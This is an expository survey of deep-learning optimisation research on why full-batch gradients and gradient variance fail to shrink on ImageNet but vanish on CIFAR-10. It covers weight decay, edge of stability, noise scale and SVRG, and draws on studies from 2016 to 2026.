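In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) found that weight decay can repeatedly destabilise training by shrinking the weights. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in most experiments with a constant learning rate and only scale-invariant weights. At the start of each period the loss is high, and large gradients lengthen the weight vector. The loss then falls until the training error is close to zero and the gradients are too small to offset weight decay. As the weights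 shrink, the effective learning rate η/‖w‖² rises, until a few large steps move the network out of the low-loss region. The loss and its gradients rise sharply, the weights grow rapidly, and the effective learning rate falls enough for a new period to begin.

In one run, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, training destabilised at about epoch 200. If the gradients had been negligible, weight decay would have halved the weights in about 177 epochs and quadrupled the effective learning rate. To test their explanation, Lobacheva and colleagues repeated the run but held the weight norm fixed from epoch 150 onward, and the loss never destabilised. When they fixed the norm from epoch 180 instead, the loss rose once and then stayed low.

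They also saw periodic behaviour with full-batch gradient descent, momentum, data augmentation and Adam. Weight decay and gradient steps stay in steady balance only if the gradient at unit weight norm doesn't get too close to zero, which can happen when a network fits its training data. Someone who stopped such a run in the quiet part of a period would measure a small gradient and could wrongly conclude that training had converged.

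### Can smaller steps restore the classical result?

The steps in the sine function example are too large for the classical theorem to apply. With any constant step size below 0.02, the gradient converges to zero. For a neural network, a step size that is safe at the start may become too large as the sharpness rises.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues estimated how many steps a VGG, an older type of convolutional network, with batch normalisation would need on CIFAR-10 if the step size were small enough to stay stable throughout training. They approximated the path that infinitesimally small steps would take, and found that the sharpness rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. A stable constant step size would therefore have to be below 0.0009, and training would need at least 16,622 full-batch steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. The reply may hold for this network, but only for a run fifty times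 as long as one that works in practice. Berthier points out that a theory based on the limit of vanishing η cannot describe the edge of stability, because the sharpness then never reaches 2/η.

Lowering the step size partway through training helps at first. Suppose the weights follow an invariant measure and the experimenter multiplies the step size η by a factor c below 1. If the curvature along the step stays the same, the expected loss falls by c(1 − c)ηE‖G‖² at the next step, or 0.09ηE‖G‖² for a tenfold cut. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for twice-differentiable networks, a large enough cut lowers the expected loss at the next step even if the curvature varies, unless the gradient was already zero, but their result doesn't cover later steps.

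After that step, the curvature and the noise can both grow. The balance equation implies that the steady-state gradient shrinks to zero only if the average of h‖g‖² grows more slowly than 1/η. At the edge of stability, h itself grows as 1/η, which cancels the direct effect of the smaller step. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and found larger gradients at smaller constant learning rates.

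The classical reply is stronger when the sharpness stops rising. If the sharpness peaks, a decaying step size eventually drops below the stability limit for that peak, provided the run is long enough. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls late in training as the network's predictions on its training examples become more confident, so even a constant step size can become stable again. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient did go to zero for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the network could fit the training images.

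A network with scale-invariant layers and weight decay has no stationary point, whatever the step size. Lobacheva and colleagues cite a proof by Li and Arora that, in a simplified setting, the loss cannot converge when training uses both batch normalisation and weight decay, but must converge when it uses only one of them. Without weight decay, plain gradient steps can only increase the norm of a scale-invariant layer's weights. The weights therefore stay away from the origin, where the curvature is unbounded, and a small enough step size can remain below the stability limit throughout training.

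## Measurements of the full-dataset gradient in image classifiers

On CIFAR-10, the full-batch gradient of a residual network can shrink almost to zero during training. On ImageNet, it has stayed level or grown, even while the network was learning well. Researchers rarely measure the full-batch gradient because one evaluation over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. Many published curves instead show minibatch gradients or estimates from a sample of the data.

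### An early example from a textbook

*Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), plots the gradient norm of a convolutional network trained for object detection. The norm rises over about 250 epochs, while the error rate on validation images falls to a low level. The chapter uses the figure to illustrate that gradient descent often does not reach a stationary point.

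The figure plots the norms of individual gradient evaluations, one point per epoch, and a solid line shows the running average of all the norms. If these were minibatch gradients, as in ordinary training, averaging their norms would not remove the noise, so the line could have risen because the variance grew, even if the full-batch gradient did not change.

The chapter also describes how curvature can slow training while the gradient stays large. A step of size η against a gradient g changes the loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, where H is the Hessian. In many networks, ‖g‖ does not shrink much during training, but gᵀHg grows more than tenfold. If ‖g‖² is 4 and gᵀHg is 80, any step size below 0.1 lowers the loss. If gᵀHg rises to 800, the limit falls to 0.01. Training may also end while the gradient is still large because engineers often stop it when the validation error stops improving.

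### ResNet-101 on ImageNet

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published the measurements that prompted them to use invariant measures to explain how a loss can level off. They trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold every 30 epochs. During training, they estimated the training loss, the norm of the full-batch gradient, and the noise, which they define as the square root of the per-example variance V.

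The loss levelled off within each 30-epoch stage. The gradient norm stayed roughly the same throughout the run, and the noise increased. In the classical bound on the squared gradient, the noise term is Lηs². If L and s² were constant, the two cuts in the learning rate would reduce this term a hundredfold. Its square root, which is comparable to a gradient norm, would fall tenfold, but the measured norm did not.

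To test whether the steps were still too large, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network for 90 epochs at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any run. Smaller learning rates gave larger gradients, more noise and greater sharpness, although the sharpness estimates varied widely. These results suggest that a modest cut in the step size would not be enough to restore convergence. They don't rule out convergence with a still smaller step, because the largest stable step shrinks as sharpness rises, so even 0.001 may have been too large.

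At the two smaller learning rates, the loss was still falling after 90 epochs, so they extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. The loss fell substantially over the longer run, but the gradient norm did not, and they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50. They also found that averaging the minibatch losses over each epoch gave a much smoother curve than computing the loss with the weights from the end of the epoch. Training logs usually contain the average, which can level off while the weights are still changing.

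Another possible cause is ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so the gradient need not shrink smoothly near a minimum. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements on Transformer-XL, a language model, using a cosine schedule and three constant learning rates, and found the same pattern, even more pronounced. They describe this model as differentiable and conclude that ReLU is not the cause, but the original Transformer-XL code, on which they based their runs, also uses ReLU in its feed-forward layers. Berthier gives better evidence that jumps in slope are unnecessary, with an example of a smooth loss on which gradient descent settles into a cycle with a large gradient.

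The last explanation they considered was estimation error. They computed each ImageNet gradient from a random sample of 160,000 images, after checking how the estimates settled as the sample grew. A sample of m images out of N overstates the squared norm by about V(1/m − 1/N), which is V/183,000 here. The estimated norm would be about 8 per cent too high with a noise scale of 30,000, the average that McCandlish and colleagues measured on ImageNet in 2018, and 63 per cent too high with a noise scale ten times larger. Rising noise could therefore hide a moderate decline in the full-batch gradient, but it could hide a fall to nearly zero only if the noise scale became far larger still.

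Zhang and colleagues did not plot the norm of the weights, which also affects the gradient because ResNet-101 uses batch normalisation. With the usual weight decay of 0.0001, the weights could shrink enough over this 90-epoch schedule to roughly double the gradient. The gradient norm could then stay level even if the gradient at unit weight norm halved. The constant-rate runs are ambiguous in a similar way, because a larger learning rate makes the norm of scale-invariant weights grow faster early in training. This may partly explain why the gradient and the noise were both smaller at the larger rates.

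### The contrast with CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10. The learning rate again started at 0.1, and they cut it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Here the gradient norm did go to zero. They had expected this, because a small cross-entropy loss forces the gradient to be small as long as the weights stay bounded.

The argument takes two steps. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has a length of at most √2(1 − p), and 1 − p is never more than the loss, −ln p. Suppose that a small change in the weights never changes the scores by more than K times its own length. Then each example's gradient is at most √2K times its loss, and averaging over the training set gives

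‖G‖ ≤ √2 K f.

With K = 10, the bound limits the full-batch gradient norm to 0.014 at a training loss of 0.001, but only to 14 at a loss of 1, which is no real restriction. The bound explains why the gradient vanishes on a dataset that the network fits almost perfectly, but it can't be used to predict the gradient's size on ImageNet, where the loss stays well above zero. For a normalised network, a fixed K also requires that the norm of the weights not become too small.

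Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, trained ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They computed the gradient over the full training set at the end of every epoch, which avoids the sampling error in the earlier ImageNet measurements. With both SGD with momentum and AdamW, the gradient norm fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on ImageNet, even though both optimisers were still making progress.

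Tran and colleagues also used different training settings for the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, they used a cosine learning-rate schedule and a weight decay of 0.0005. On ImageNet, they cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs and used a weight decay of 0.0001. In a scale-invariant layer, stronger weight decay and a learning rate close to zero both tend to enlarge the gradient. The difference in settings should therefore have favoured a rise on CIFAR-10 and is unlikely to explain why the gradient fell there.

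Tran and colleagues also trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 for a million steps each, and estimated their gradients from batches of 100,000. The gradient norm fell for BERT with AdamW, but hardly decreased for GPT-2 with either optimiser.

In 2025, Defazio found that the gradient norm also rose in another ImageNet run, which trained a ResNet-50 with momentum and a cosine schedule. The rise was roughly linear over the whole run and separate from the sharper rise near the end that the theory of weight decay explains. Minibatch noise contributes to the logged norm, so the curve is weaker evidence about the full-batch gradient than Tran and colleagues' curve. In Defazio's language-model runs, a model with 120 million weights showed the late rise when trained on 200 billion tokens, but a run of 10 billion tokens, a common length for comparing optimisers, was too short to show it.

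### Whether the network fits its training data

The difference between the datasets most likely arises because the networks can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but not ImageNet. When a network can fit every training example (interpolation), the gradient noise vanishes near the minimum and SGD can settle there. Otherwise, with a finite step size, the noise keeps the weights moving and the full-batch gradient above zero.

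In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training four-layer convolutional networks with width settings of 8 and 64, both on CIFAR-10. Only the wider network could classify every training image correctly. All the trainable weights were scale-invariant, and after each step they rescaled the weights to a total norm of 1, so changes in weight norm could not affect the gradient. They used plain SGD with constant learning rates and batches of 128.

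The full-batch gradient norm levelled off above zero in the narrow network once training had settled. In the wide network, it kept falling at small learning rates, as did the gradients of individual batches. At rates between 0.001 and 0.01, the wide network's loss also levelled off instead of converging to a minimum, so fitting the data was not enough to ensure convergence.

These experiments can separate run length from the ability to fit the data. The table assumes a batch size of 256 for the ImageNet runs.

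| Study | Network and data | Epochs | Steps | Full-batch gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 78,000 | Falls |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 90 | 450,000 | Roughly level |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet, constant rate | 300 | 1.5 million | Does not fall |
| Sadrtdinov and colleagues | Narrow network, CIFAR-10 | About 4,100 | 1.6 million | Levels off above zero |
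| Sadrtdinov and colleagues | Wide network, CIFAR-10, small rates | About 4,100 | 1.6 million | Falls |

The ImageNet runs took many more steps than the ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the contrast. A shortage of passes through the data doesn't fully explain it either, because the 300-epoch run made more passes than the ResNet-18 run. But the 300-epoch run kept its learning rate at 0.01 to the end, while the CIFAR-10 schedule lowered its rate to nearly zero. The narrow network gives clearer evidence, since its gradient levelled off even after thousands of passes, though at its smallest learning rates training had not yet settled when the run ended.

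Dataset size matters only relative to what the network can fit. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained the wide network on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and compared how fast the full-batch gradient norm and the average stochastic gradient norm fell. Near a minimum shared by all the images, the two norms should fall in proportion. With all 50,000 images, however, the stochastic norm fell only as the 0.78th power of the full-batch norm, so when the full-batch norm fell 100-fold, the stochastic norm fell 36-fold. The exponent approached 1 on smaller subsets.

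An exponent of 0.78 suggests that even the wide network may not have been able to fit the full dataset perfectly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that finding out would take an impractical number of training steps. The ability to fit the data is therefore a matter of degree in practice, and the number of weights is a poor guide to it. ResNet-101 has about 44.5 million weights, or 35 for each ImageNet training image, yet it does not fit the images closely in a standard training run.

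Data augmentation is a further complication because it changes each image at random every time the network trains on it. The public code that Zhang and colleagues adapted for CIFAR-10 shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes flips it. This gives 162 versions of each image, or 8.1 million in total, more than six times the number of original photographs in ImageNet. The gradient still went to zero, so augmentation does not rule out convergence when the network can easily fit all the altered images. ImageNet training usually crops and resizes images much more aggressively, which makes them harder to fit.

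Augmentation also means that the gradient can be measured on either the altered images or the originals. The training loss averages over all the altered versions of each image, so the gradient on the original images may be nonzero even at an exact stationary point of the training loss. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same network with and without augmentation and measuring both gradients.

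This explanation does not easily account for BERT. Tran and colleagues stopped training before the model had gone through its dataset once, so it could not have memorised the text, but its gradient norm still fell with AdamW. The gradient can therefore shrink without a perfect fit, although a perfect fit may be necessary for it to vanish at a constant learning rate. BERT's decline may be partly due to larger weights in approximately scale-invariant layers, since AdamW consistently produced larger weights than SGD in these experiments.

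### Does the ImageNet result count against the theory?

Tran and colleagues conclude that a small gradient may be the wrong criterion for convergence in practice. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that theorists should study how the distribution of the weights settles rather than whether the weights reach a point. They suggest that this mismatch between theory and practice may explain why variance reduction, a set of methods for finding stationary points faster, has had little success in training large networks. But they accept that the older analyses may still hold for networks that can fit their training data, as on CIFAR-10.

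The ImageNet curves support their doubts in one important respect. Many theorems bound the smallest gradient found during a run. If the gradient norm rises throughout training, the smallest gradient occurs near the start, when the network classifies images badly. Ghadimi and Lan's procedure, which keeps the candidate with the smallest estimated gradient, would then choose a nearly untrained network over a good one.

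Tran and colleagues also interpret the rising norm as a sign that the weights are moving further from a stationary point, but the norm can rise without this happening. A gradient can grow on the way to a minimum, as it did for the loss x²/(1 + x²) discussed earlier, and in a normalised network it can grow simply because the weight vector has become shorter. A large gradient shows only that the weights are not at a stationary point.

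These runs arguably never met the conditions of the classical theorem. *Increasing Batch Size Improves Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (Kamo and Iiduka, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for momentum. Its noise term is proportional to Lησ²/B, where σ² bounds the per-example variance. As in the classical bound, this term never vanishes at a constant learning rate η and batch size B, so a gradient that levels off above zero is compatible with the theorem.

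The theorem also requires a very small learning rate, at most about 0.0027/L with the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9 and PyTorch's definition of the learning rate. Tran and colleagues estimated L from how much the minibatch gradient changed between consecutive steps, and in many of their runs the estimates were between 1,000 and 1 million. Even if L is 1,000, the limit is 0.0000027, and the standard starting rate of 0.1 is about 37,000 times too large.

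The theorem would guarantee little about a run that respected this limit. An untrained ImageNet classifier has a loss of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. After 450,000 steps at the largest permitted rate, the part of the bound that shrinks over the run would still be about 1.1, so the theorem would allow a gradient norm of about 1 even without any noise. The ImageNet measurements therefore don't refute the theorem, but it is nearly useless for predicting what happens in a 90-epoch run.

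Tran and colleagues found further evidence that optimisers take steps too long for the classical argument. After each update, they took the gradient of a fresh minibatch and computed its inner product with the step the optimiser had just taken. The average was positive in almost all their neural-network runs, so the loss was already rising in the direction of the last step. They see this as a problem for the standard proof, which relies on each step going downhill.

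A positive value is less surprising when the loss is almost level. For plain SGD with constant curvature h along the step, the expected inner product of the step and the full-batch gradient at the end of the step is −η‖G‖² + η²h‖g‖², averaged over minibatches. When the loss is steady, h‖g‖² averages 2‖G‖²/η, so the inner product averages η‖G‖², which is positive unless the full-batch gradient G is zero. Steps would therefore be expected to start downhill and end uphill when the loss has levelled off away from a stationary point.

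If noise keeps the gradient from shrinking, larger batches should help, and several experiments from 2025 suggest that they do. Kondo and Iiduka (2025), in *Accelerating SGDM via Learning Rate and Batch Size Schedules*, trained a ResNet-18 for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At the end of each epoch, they averaged the gradients of all the minibatches at fixed weights to obtain the full-batch gradient. They ran each of four schedules three times:

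| Batch size | Learning rate | Rank by gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Decreasing | Largest |
| Growing | Constant or decreasing | Second largest |
| Growing | Growing | Third largest |
| Growing | With a warm-up, which raises it early in training | Smallest |

The ranking is consistent with the idea that noise keeps the gradient large, but the learning rates also differ, so batch size may not explain the whole ranking. In runs with heavy-ball momentum, a higher learning rate also reduced the gradient norm faster. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs with constant learning rates, larger rates likewise gave smaller gradients.

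Imaizumi and Iiduka (2025), in *Both Asymptotic and Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum using Increasing Batch Size*, come closer to isolating the effect of batch size. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, starting with batches of 8 and doubling the size every 30 epochs. The smallest full-batch gradient norm reached so far changed sharply at epochs 30 and 60, when the batch size increased. This running minimum can never rise, so it would not show the gradient growing between those epochs.

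Kondo and Iiduka's bound for a constant batch size never falls below a fixed level, even when the learning rate decreases to zero. They stress that this is a limitation of their proof, not a property of SGD with momentum. Likewise, a bound that stays above zero is consistent with the persistent gradient on ImageNet but does not predict it. Testing whether noise and large steps keep that gradient from shrinking would require an ImageNet run whose batch size grows and whose learning rate falls below the stability limit and stays there long enough for the loss to settle. If the full-batch gradient still failed to shrink, there would have to be another explanation.

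## Measurements of gradient variance in image classifiers

Faghri and colleagues (2020) found that gradient variance fell during training on MNIST but rose on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 network was small and did not reach zero training loss, so the rise may not occur in networks that fit the data. Other experiments provide less direct evidence. Measurements of the noise scale show that noise grows relative to the full-batch gradient, and methods designed to cancel the noise have had little success in deep convolutional networks.

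### How to measure the variance

Experimenters measure gradient variance by pausing training and computing the gradients of many random minibatches at the same weights. The variance of each weight's gradient across the minibatches estimates the sampling noise. The sum of these variances over all weights estimates V/B, the per-example variance V divided by the batch size B, but Faghri and colleagues report the average per weight.

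On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they drew 50 minibatches of 128 images every 500 training steps, which adds about 10 per cent to the computation. On ImageNet, they drew 10 minibatches every 1,000 steps, which adds about 1 per cent. Ten draws give a rough estimate of a single weight's gradient variance, with a typical error of 47 per cent if the noise is Gaussian. Averaging over millions of weights greatly reduces the error if the noise has many independent directions, but not if most of the noise lies in a few directions.

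Data augmentation adds noise of its own, as does dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the rest of the minibatch, as *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) points out. An image then has no gradient of its own, so doubling the batch size may not exactly halve the variance.

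The choice of statistic matters too. *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the total variance, the variance along the noisiest direction, and a measure based on the angles between pairs of minibatch gradients. If every gradient doubles in length, the first two quadruple, but the angles stay the same. In a scale-invariant network, gradients get longer as the weights shrink, so the total variance could rise without any change in the angles.

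### Results on three datasets

Faghri and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-8 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. All three runs used momentum and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate tenfold after 40,000 steps and again after 60,000, and used a similar schedule on ImageNet. The epochs below are calculated from the batch sizes and step counts they list.

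| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Epochs | 107 | 205 | 8 |
| Average variance per weight | Falls below 10⁻⁸ | Rises, reaching 10⁻⁴ | Rises, but stays below 10⁻⁶ |
| Normalised variance | Falls, well below 1 | Rises, but stays below 1 | Rises above 1 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the variance rose most noticeably after the learning-rate cuts. Each curve comes from one run, and its shaded band shows the scatter within a moving window of steps, not differences between runs. The ImageNet run covered only about 8 epochs, while a standard run takes 90. However, Zhang and colleagues also found rising noise in their longer ResNet-101 runs on ImageNet.

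The averages are hard to compare across networks because they depend on the number of weights. The ResNet-8 has about 150,000 weights, by the paper's rough estimate of three per training image, so an average of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a total of about 15. The ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, and its total is below 12. The hundredfold gap between the averages therefore mostly disappears in the totals.

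Faghri and colleagues call the MNIST variance numerically zero and take it as a sign that the strong growth condition holds. But an average variance of 10⁻⁸ per weight still allows a total of about 0.02 across 1.86 million weights. The falling normalised variance is better evidence, because the condition limits the noise relative to the squared full-batch gradient. However, one run can only test the condition at the weights it passes through.

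The ResNet-8 has no normalisation layers, so the rise in its gradient variance cannot come from shrinking scale-invariant weights. On ImageNet, shrinking weights could multiply the variance by at most about 3.2 after a tenfold learning-rate cut, if the gradient at unit weight norm stays the same. This shrinkage would leave the normalised variance of the scale-invariant layers unchanged, but the measured normalised variance also rose.

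### What a normalised variance of 1 means

The paper defines normalised variance as a slope's variance divided by its mean square. This ratio cannot exceed 1 without a sampling correction, and the usual correction for ten minibatches raises the maximum to 10/9. Under this definition, the ImageNet curve could pass 1 only slightly.

Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, gives a different definition in an appendix. There, the ratio is ζ = (V/B)/‖G‖², where G is the full-batch gradient, and it has no upper limit. For a step of size 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant, the expected loss falls by at least

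‖G‖²(1 − ζ)/(2L).

At ζ = 0.1, noise removes a tenth of the guaranteed progress, so a larger batch would help little. At ζ = 1, noise removes all of it, and reducing the variance becomes more useful. Faghri uses this argument to explain why the normalised variance tracks training speed better than the variance itself does.

With this definition, ζ is the gradient noise scale divided by 128. The noise scale that McCandlish and colleagues measured for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 would give a ζ of about 3 early in training and 16 on average, but the ResNet-8 curve never reaches 1. The networks differ, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other, but whether a curve is above or below 1 means little until it is clear which formula produced the curves. Both formulas give the same direction of change for a single weight, because when one ratio is x, the other is x/(1 + x), which increases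 with x.

### Learning rate and the ability to fit the data

Faghri and colleagues are inconsistent about how the learning rate affects gradient variance. Their abstract associates smaller rates with higher variance, which agrees with their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs, where variance rose after each cut in the learning rate. In a second set of experiments, they again found more variance at smaller rates, but then wrote that the deep networks had shown the opposite. That sentence, which Faghri's thesis repeats, is probably a mistake, since variance was higher at smaller rates in both sets of experiments and in the constant-rate ResNet-101 runs.

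The second set used random-features models. Such a model passes its input through a layer of fixed random weights and then a ReLU, and only the output weights are trained. Faghri and colleagues trained hundreds of these models on synthetic data, with labels from another random network. They held the number of random features at 1,000 and varied the training set size from 100 to 10,000 examples.

Only the learning rate and the number of features per training example clearly affected the variance. With ten features per example, the variance was below 10⁻⁵. The normalised variance was above 1 with fewer than five features per example and below 1 with many more. The size of the network that produced the labels made little difference, although it affects how well such models perform on new data.

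Larger learning rates gave lower variance, especially in models with many features per example, probably because larger steps bring an easily fitted model closer to zero loss in the same number of steps. These results support the link between fitting the data and low variance, but they don't test whether variance rises in deep networks because the output becomes more sensitive to the weights. The output of a random-features model is linear in the trained weights, so its sensitivity to them cannot grow during training.

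### Why the variance rose on CIFAR-10

The shrinking full-batch gradients that Zhang, Tran and their colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the rising variance in the ResNet-8. The full-batch gradient can shrink while each example's gradient stays large, if the examples' gradients cancel each other out. The networks also had very different capacities, as a standard ResNet-18 has about 220 weights per CIFAR-10 image, compared with about three in the ResNet-8.

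In the thesis, Faghri adds that none of the models in the study reached zero training loss in the time available. With a larger model, longer training and a lower learning rate, Faghri expects the variance to fall to zero eventually. This prediction agrees with the theory of interpolation, but these experiments did not confirm it. If it is correct, lowering the learning rate could raise the variance soon afterwards and still help it fall to zero in a much longer run.

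Faghri and colleagues suggest that the rise may occur because each training example's gradient becomes more distinct as training progresses, but they do not test this hypothesis separately. It could explain only part of the rise. V is the mean squared length of the examples' gradients minus ‖G‖², so if the gradients become less aligned but keep the same mean squared length, V can grow by at most the initial value of ‖G‖². With a noise scale of 400, for example, that is an increase of only 0.25 per cent.

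A large rise in V therefore requires the gradients of at least some examples to grow longer. With cross-entropy, this can happen while the loss falls if the scores become much more sensitive to the weights. Less alignment between the individual gradients could still explain a large rise in the normalised variance, because it shrinks the full-batch gradient. An experiment could separate these effects by recording both the lengths of the individual gradients and the angles between them.

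### Clusters, duplicates and wrong labels

Faghri and colleagues looked for structure in the noise by grouping training examples with similar gradients. They then built each minibatch by drawing one example from every group and weighting it by the group's size. The minibatch gradient is still correct on average, but differences between groups no longer add noise.

Suppose half the training set consists of copies of one example with gradient 3, and the gradients in the other half have mean 1 and variance 1. The mean gradient of a random batch of two has a variance of 0.75. Drawing one example from each half reduces this to 0.25, because every copy gives the same gradient.

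Faghri and colleagues compared this clustering method with doubling the batch size, which halves the variance. Clustering did better on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it usually reduced the variance by less than half, and on ImageNet it gave no improvement. The ImageNet gradients may have no useful clusters, or the method may have missed them because it approximates the gradients to save computation.

They created duplicates to check that the method could find them. In the random-features experiments, copies of five examples made up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the training set, and the advantage of clustering grew with this proportion. Clustering also greatly reduced the variance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they added many copies of a few images. According to the thesis, they copied ten images 10,000 times each. It gives the ratio of copies to original images as 20, although the ratio calculated from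 these numbers is 2.

On CIFAR-10, the variance of the clustered estimate sometimes rose suddenly and then fell, although the groups had not changed. Faghri and colleagues suspected that wrongly labelled images made the network switch between states with very different gradients. When they replaced 10 per cent of the labels with random ones, the fluctuations disappeared. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels, only reduced the fluctuations.

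The experiment is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't identify the images responsible. It also measures only fluctuations in the clustered estimate, so it isn't evidence that wrong labels cause the long-term rise in ordinary gradient variance. The thesis reports that, after the first learning-rate cut, new groups would be needed at least every 100 steps to remove the fluctuations without changing the labels. The pattern of individual gradients therefore changes quickly even at a reduced learning rate.

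### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues derived the noise scale from the expected change in the loss over one step. If H is the Hessian and Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, a step with learning rate η gives

E f(w′) ≈ f(w) − η‖G‖² + (η²/2)(GᵀHG + trace(HΣ)/B).

With the best choice of η, the loss falls by Δ/(1 + B*/B), where Δ is the improvement without noise and

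B* = trace(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

A batch of B* examples achieves half the noiseless improvement, and a batch four times as large achieves 80 per cent but takes four times the computation. If the curvature is the same in every direction, B* equals the simpler ratio V/‖G‖². McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but they found the two quantities usually differ only by a small constant factor.

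"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" (McCandlish et al., 2018) reports that the simple noise scale, the gradient variance V divided by the squared norm of the full-batch gradient ‖G‖², grew during training on all four image datasets tested. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase of training and later reached hundreds of thousands or millions. McCandlish et al. had expected growth because the full-batch gradient should shrink near a minimum while the noise stays roughly constant. The ratio can rise even if the variance falls. For example, if V falls tenfold and ‖G‖² falls a hundredfold, the noise scale grows tenfold.

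On MNIST, McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rose from about 50 early in training to an average of 900, whereas Faghri and colleagues found that normalised variance fell. Dropout may explain the difference. The convolutional network in the first study had a dropout layer, which adds noise even when the network fits every image, while the fully connected network in the second had none.

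The noise scale also depends strongly on the learning rate. In one experiment, McCandlish and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. When they divided the learning rate by 16, the noise scale rose about sixteenfold, and it returned to roughly its old value when they restored the rate. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold had the same effect.

In Bertsekas's parabolas, the noise scale grows after a learning-rate cut even though the variance V is always 1/3. A lower learning rate reduces the long-run value of ‖G‖², so the noise scale is 19 for η = 0.1 and 199 for η = 0.01. A smaller full-batch gradient can therefore be enough to raise the noise scale after a cut, but it doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results of Faghri and colleagues, who saw the variance itself rise.

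*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger set of measurements, covering the noise scale in 433 training runs. Of these, 180 trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with a different combination of network width (three widths, from 11 million to 179 million weights), batch size (32 to 16,384) and learning rate (0.00001 to 0.1). Each of the 180 runs lasted 200 epochs and used AdamW without weight decay.

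In the well-tuned runs, the noise scale rose to tens of thousands of images as the training loss fell. At the same loss, it was similar for all three widths, so larger networks reached higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. This confirms the 2018 pattern for larger residual networks, but it doesn't establish that their gradient variance rose.

The noise scale can also grow in a network that nearly fits its data. In the wide network trained by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, the full-batch gradient shrank faster than the stochastic gradient. The full-batch norm fell 100-fold, while the ratio of the squared stochastic norm to the squared full-batch norm grew 7.7-fold. Aach and colleagues plot V and ‖G‖² separately in their main text only for a language model, but they published both values for every run, so others can check which of them changed in the ResNets.

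Aach and colleagues also tested the noise scale as a guide to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. The noise scale tended to be too high for CIFAR-10 classification and too low for language and image generation. For classification, it nearly matched the critical batch size when they used the original definition, which tolerates more wasted computation. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) argues that the link between the two quantities depends on strong assumptions, and proposes measuring the critical batch size of language models directly, with a small amount of extra training. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) instead changes the measure of length used in the noise scale to suit optimisers that don't step along the ordinary gradient.

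### Attempts to cancel the noise

Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG) is a method that uses an old gradient to remove noise from a new one. It saves a snapshot of the weights, w̃, usually once per epoch, and computes the full-batch gradient there. For a minibatch i, it then replaces the usual gradient with

∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + ∇f(w̃).

The last two terms cancel on average, so the estimate remains unbiased. If the minibatch's gradient deviates from the full-batch gradient in the same way at w and w̃, the noise cancels too. For Bertsekas's parabolas, the noise cancels exactly because the example's gradient is w − m at the current weight and w̃ − m at the snapshot. The estimate is therefore w, the full-batch gradient, whichever example the algorithm draws.

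In a deep network, how much SVRG reduces the gradient variance depends on the correlation ρ between the current and old gradients. If both have the same variance, SVRG multiplies that variance by 2(1 − ρ). Each SVRG step takes about three times as much computation as an SGD step, so Defazio and Bottou estimate that SVRG must reduce the variance at least threefold to be worthwhile. This requires a correlation above 0.83.

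Defazio and Bottou tested SVRG on CIFAR-10 in 2018. As precautions, they applied the same random alteration to each image at the snapshot and in the following epoch, and kept the snapshot calculations from corrupting the running averages in batch normalisation. They then compared the variance of SVRG and ordinary SGD gradients at several points within each epoch.

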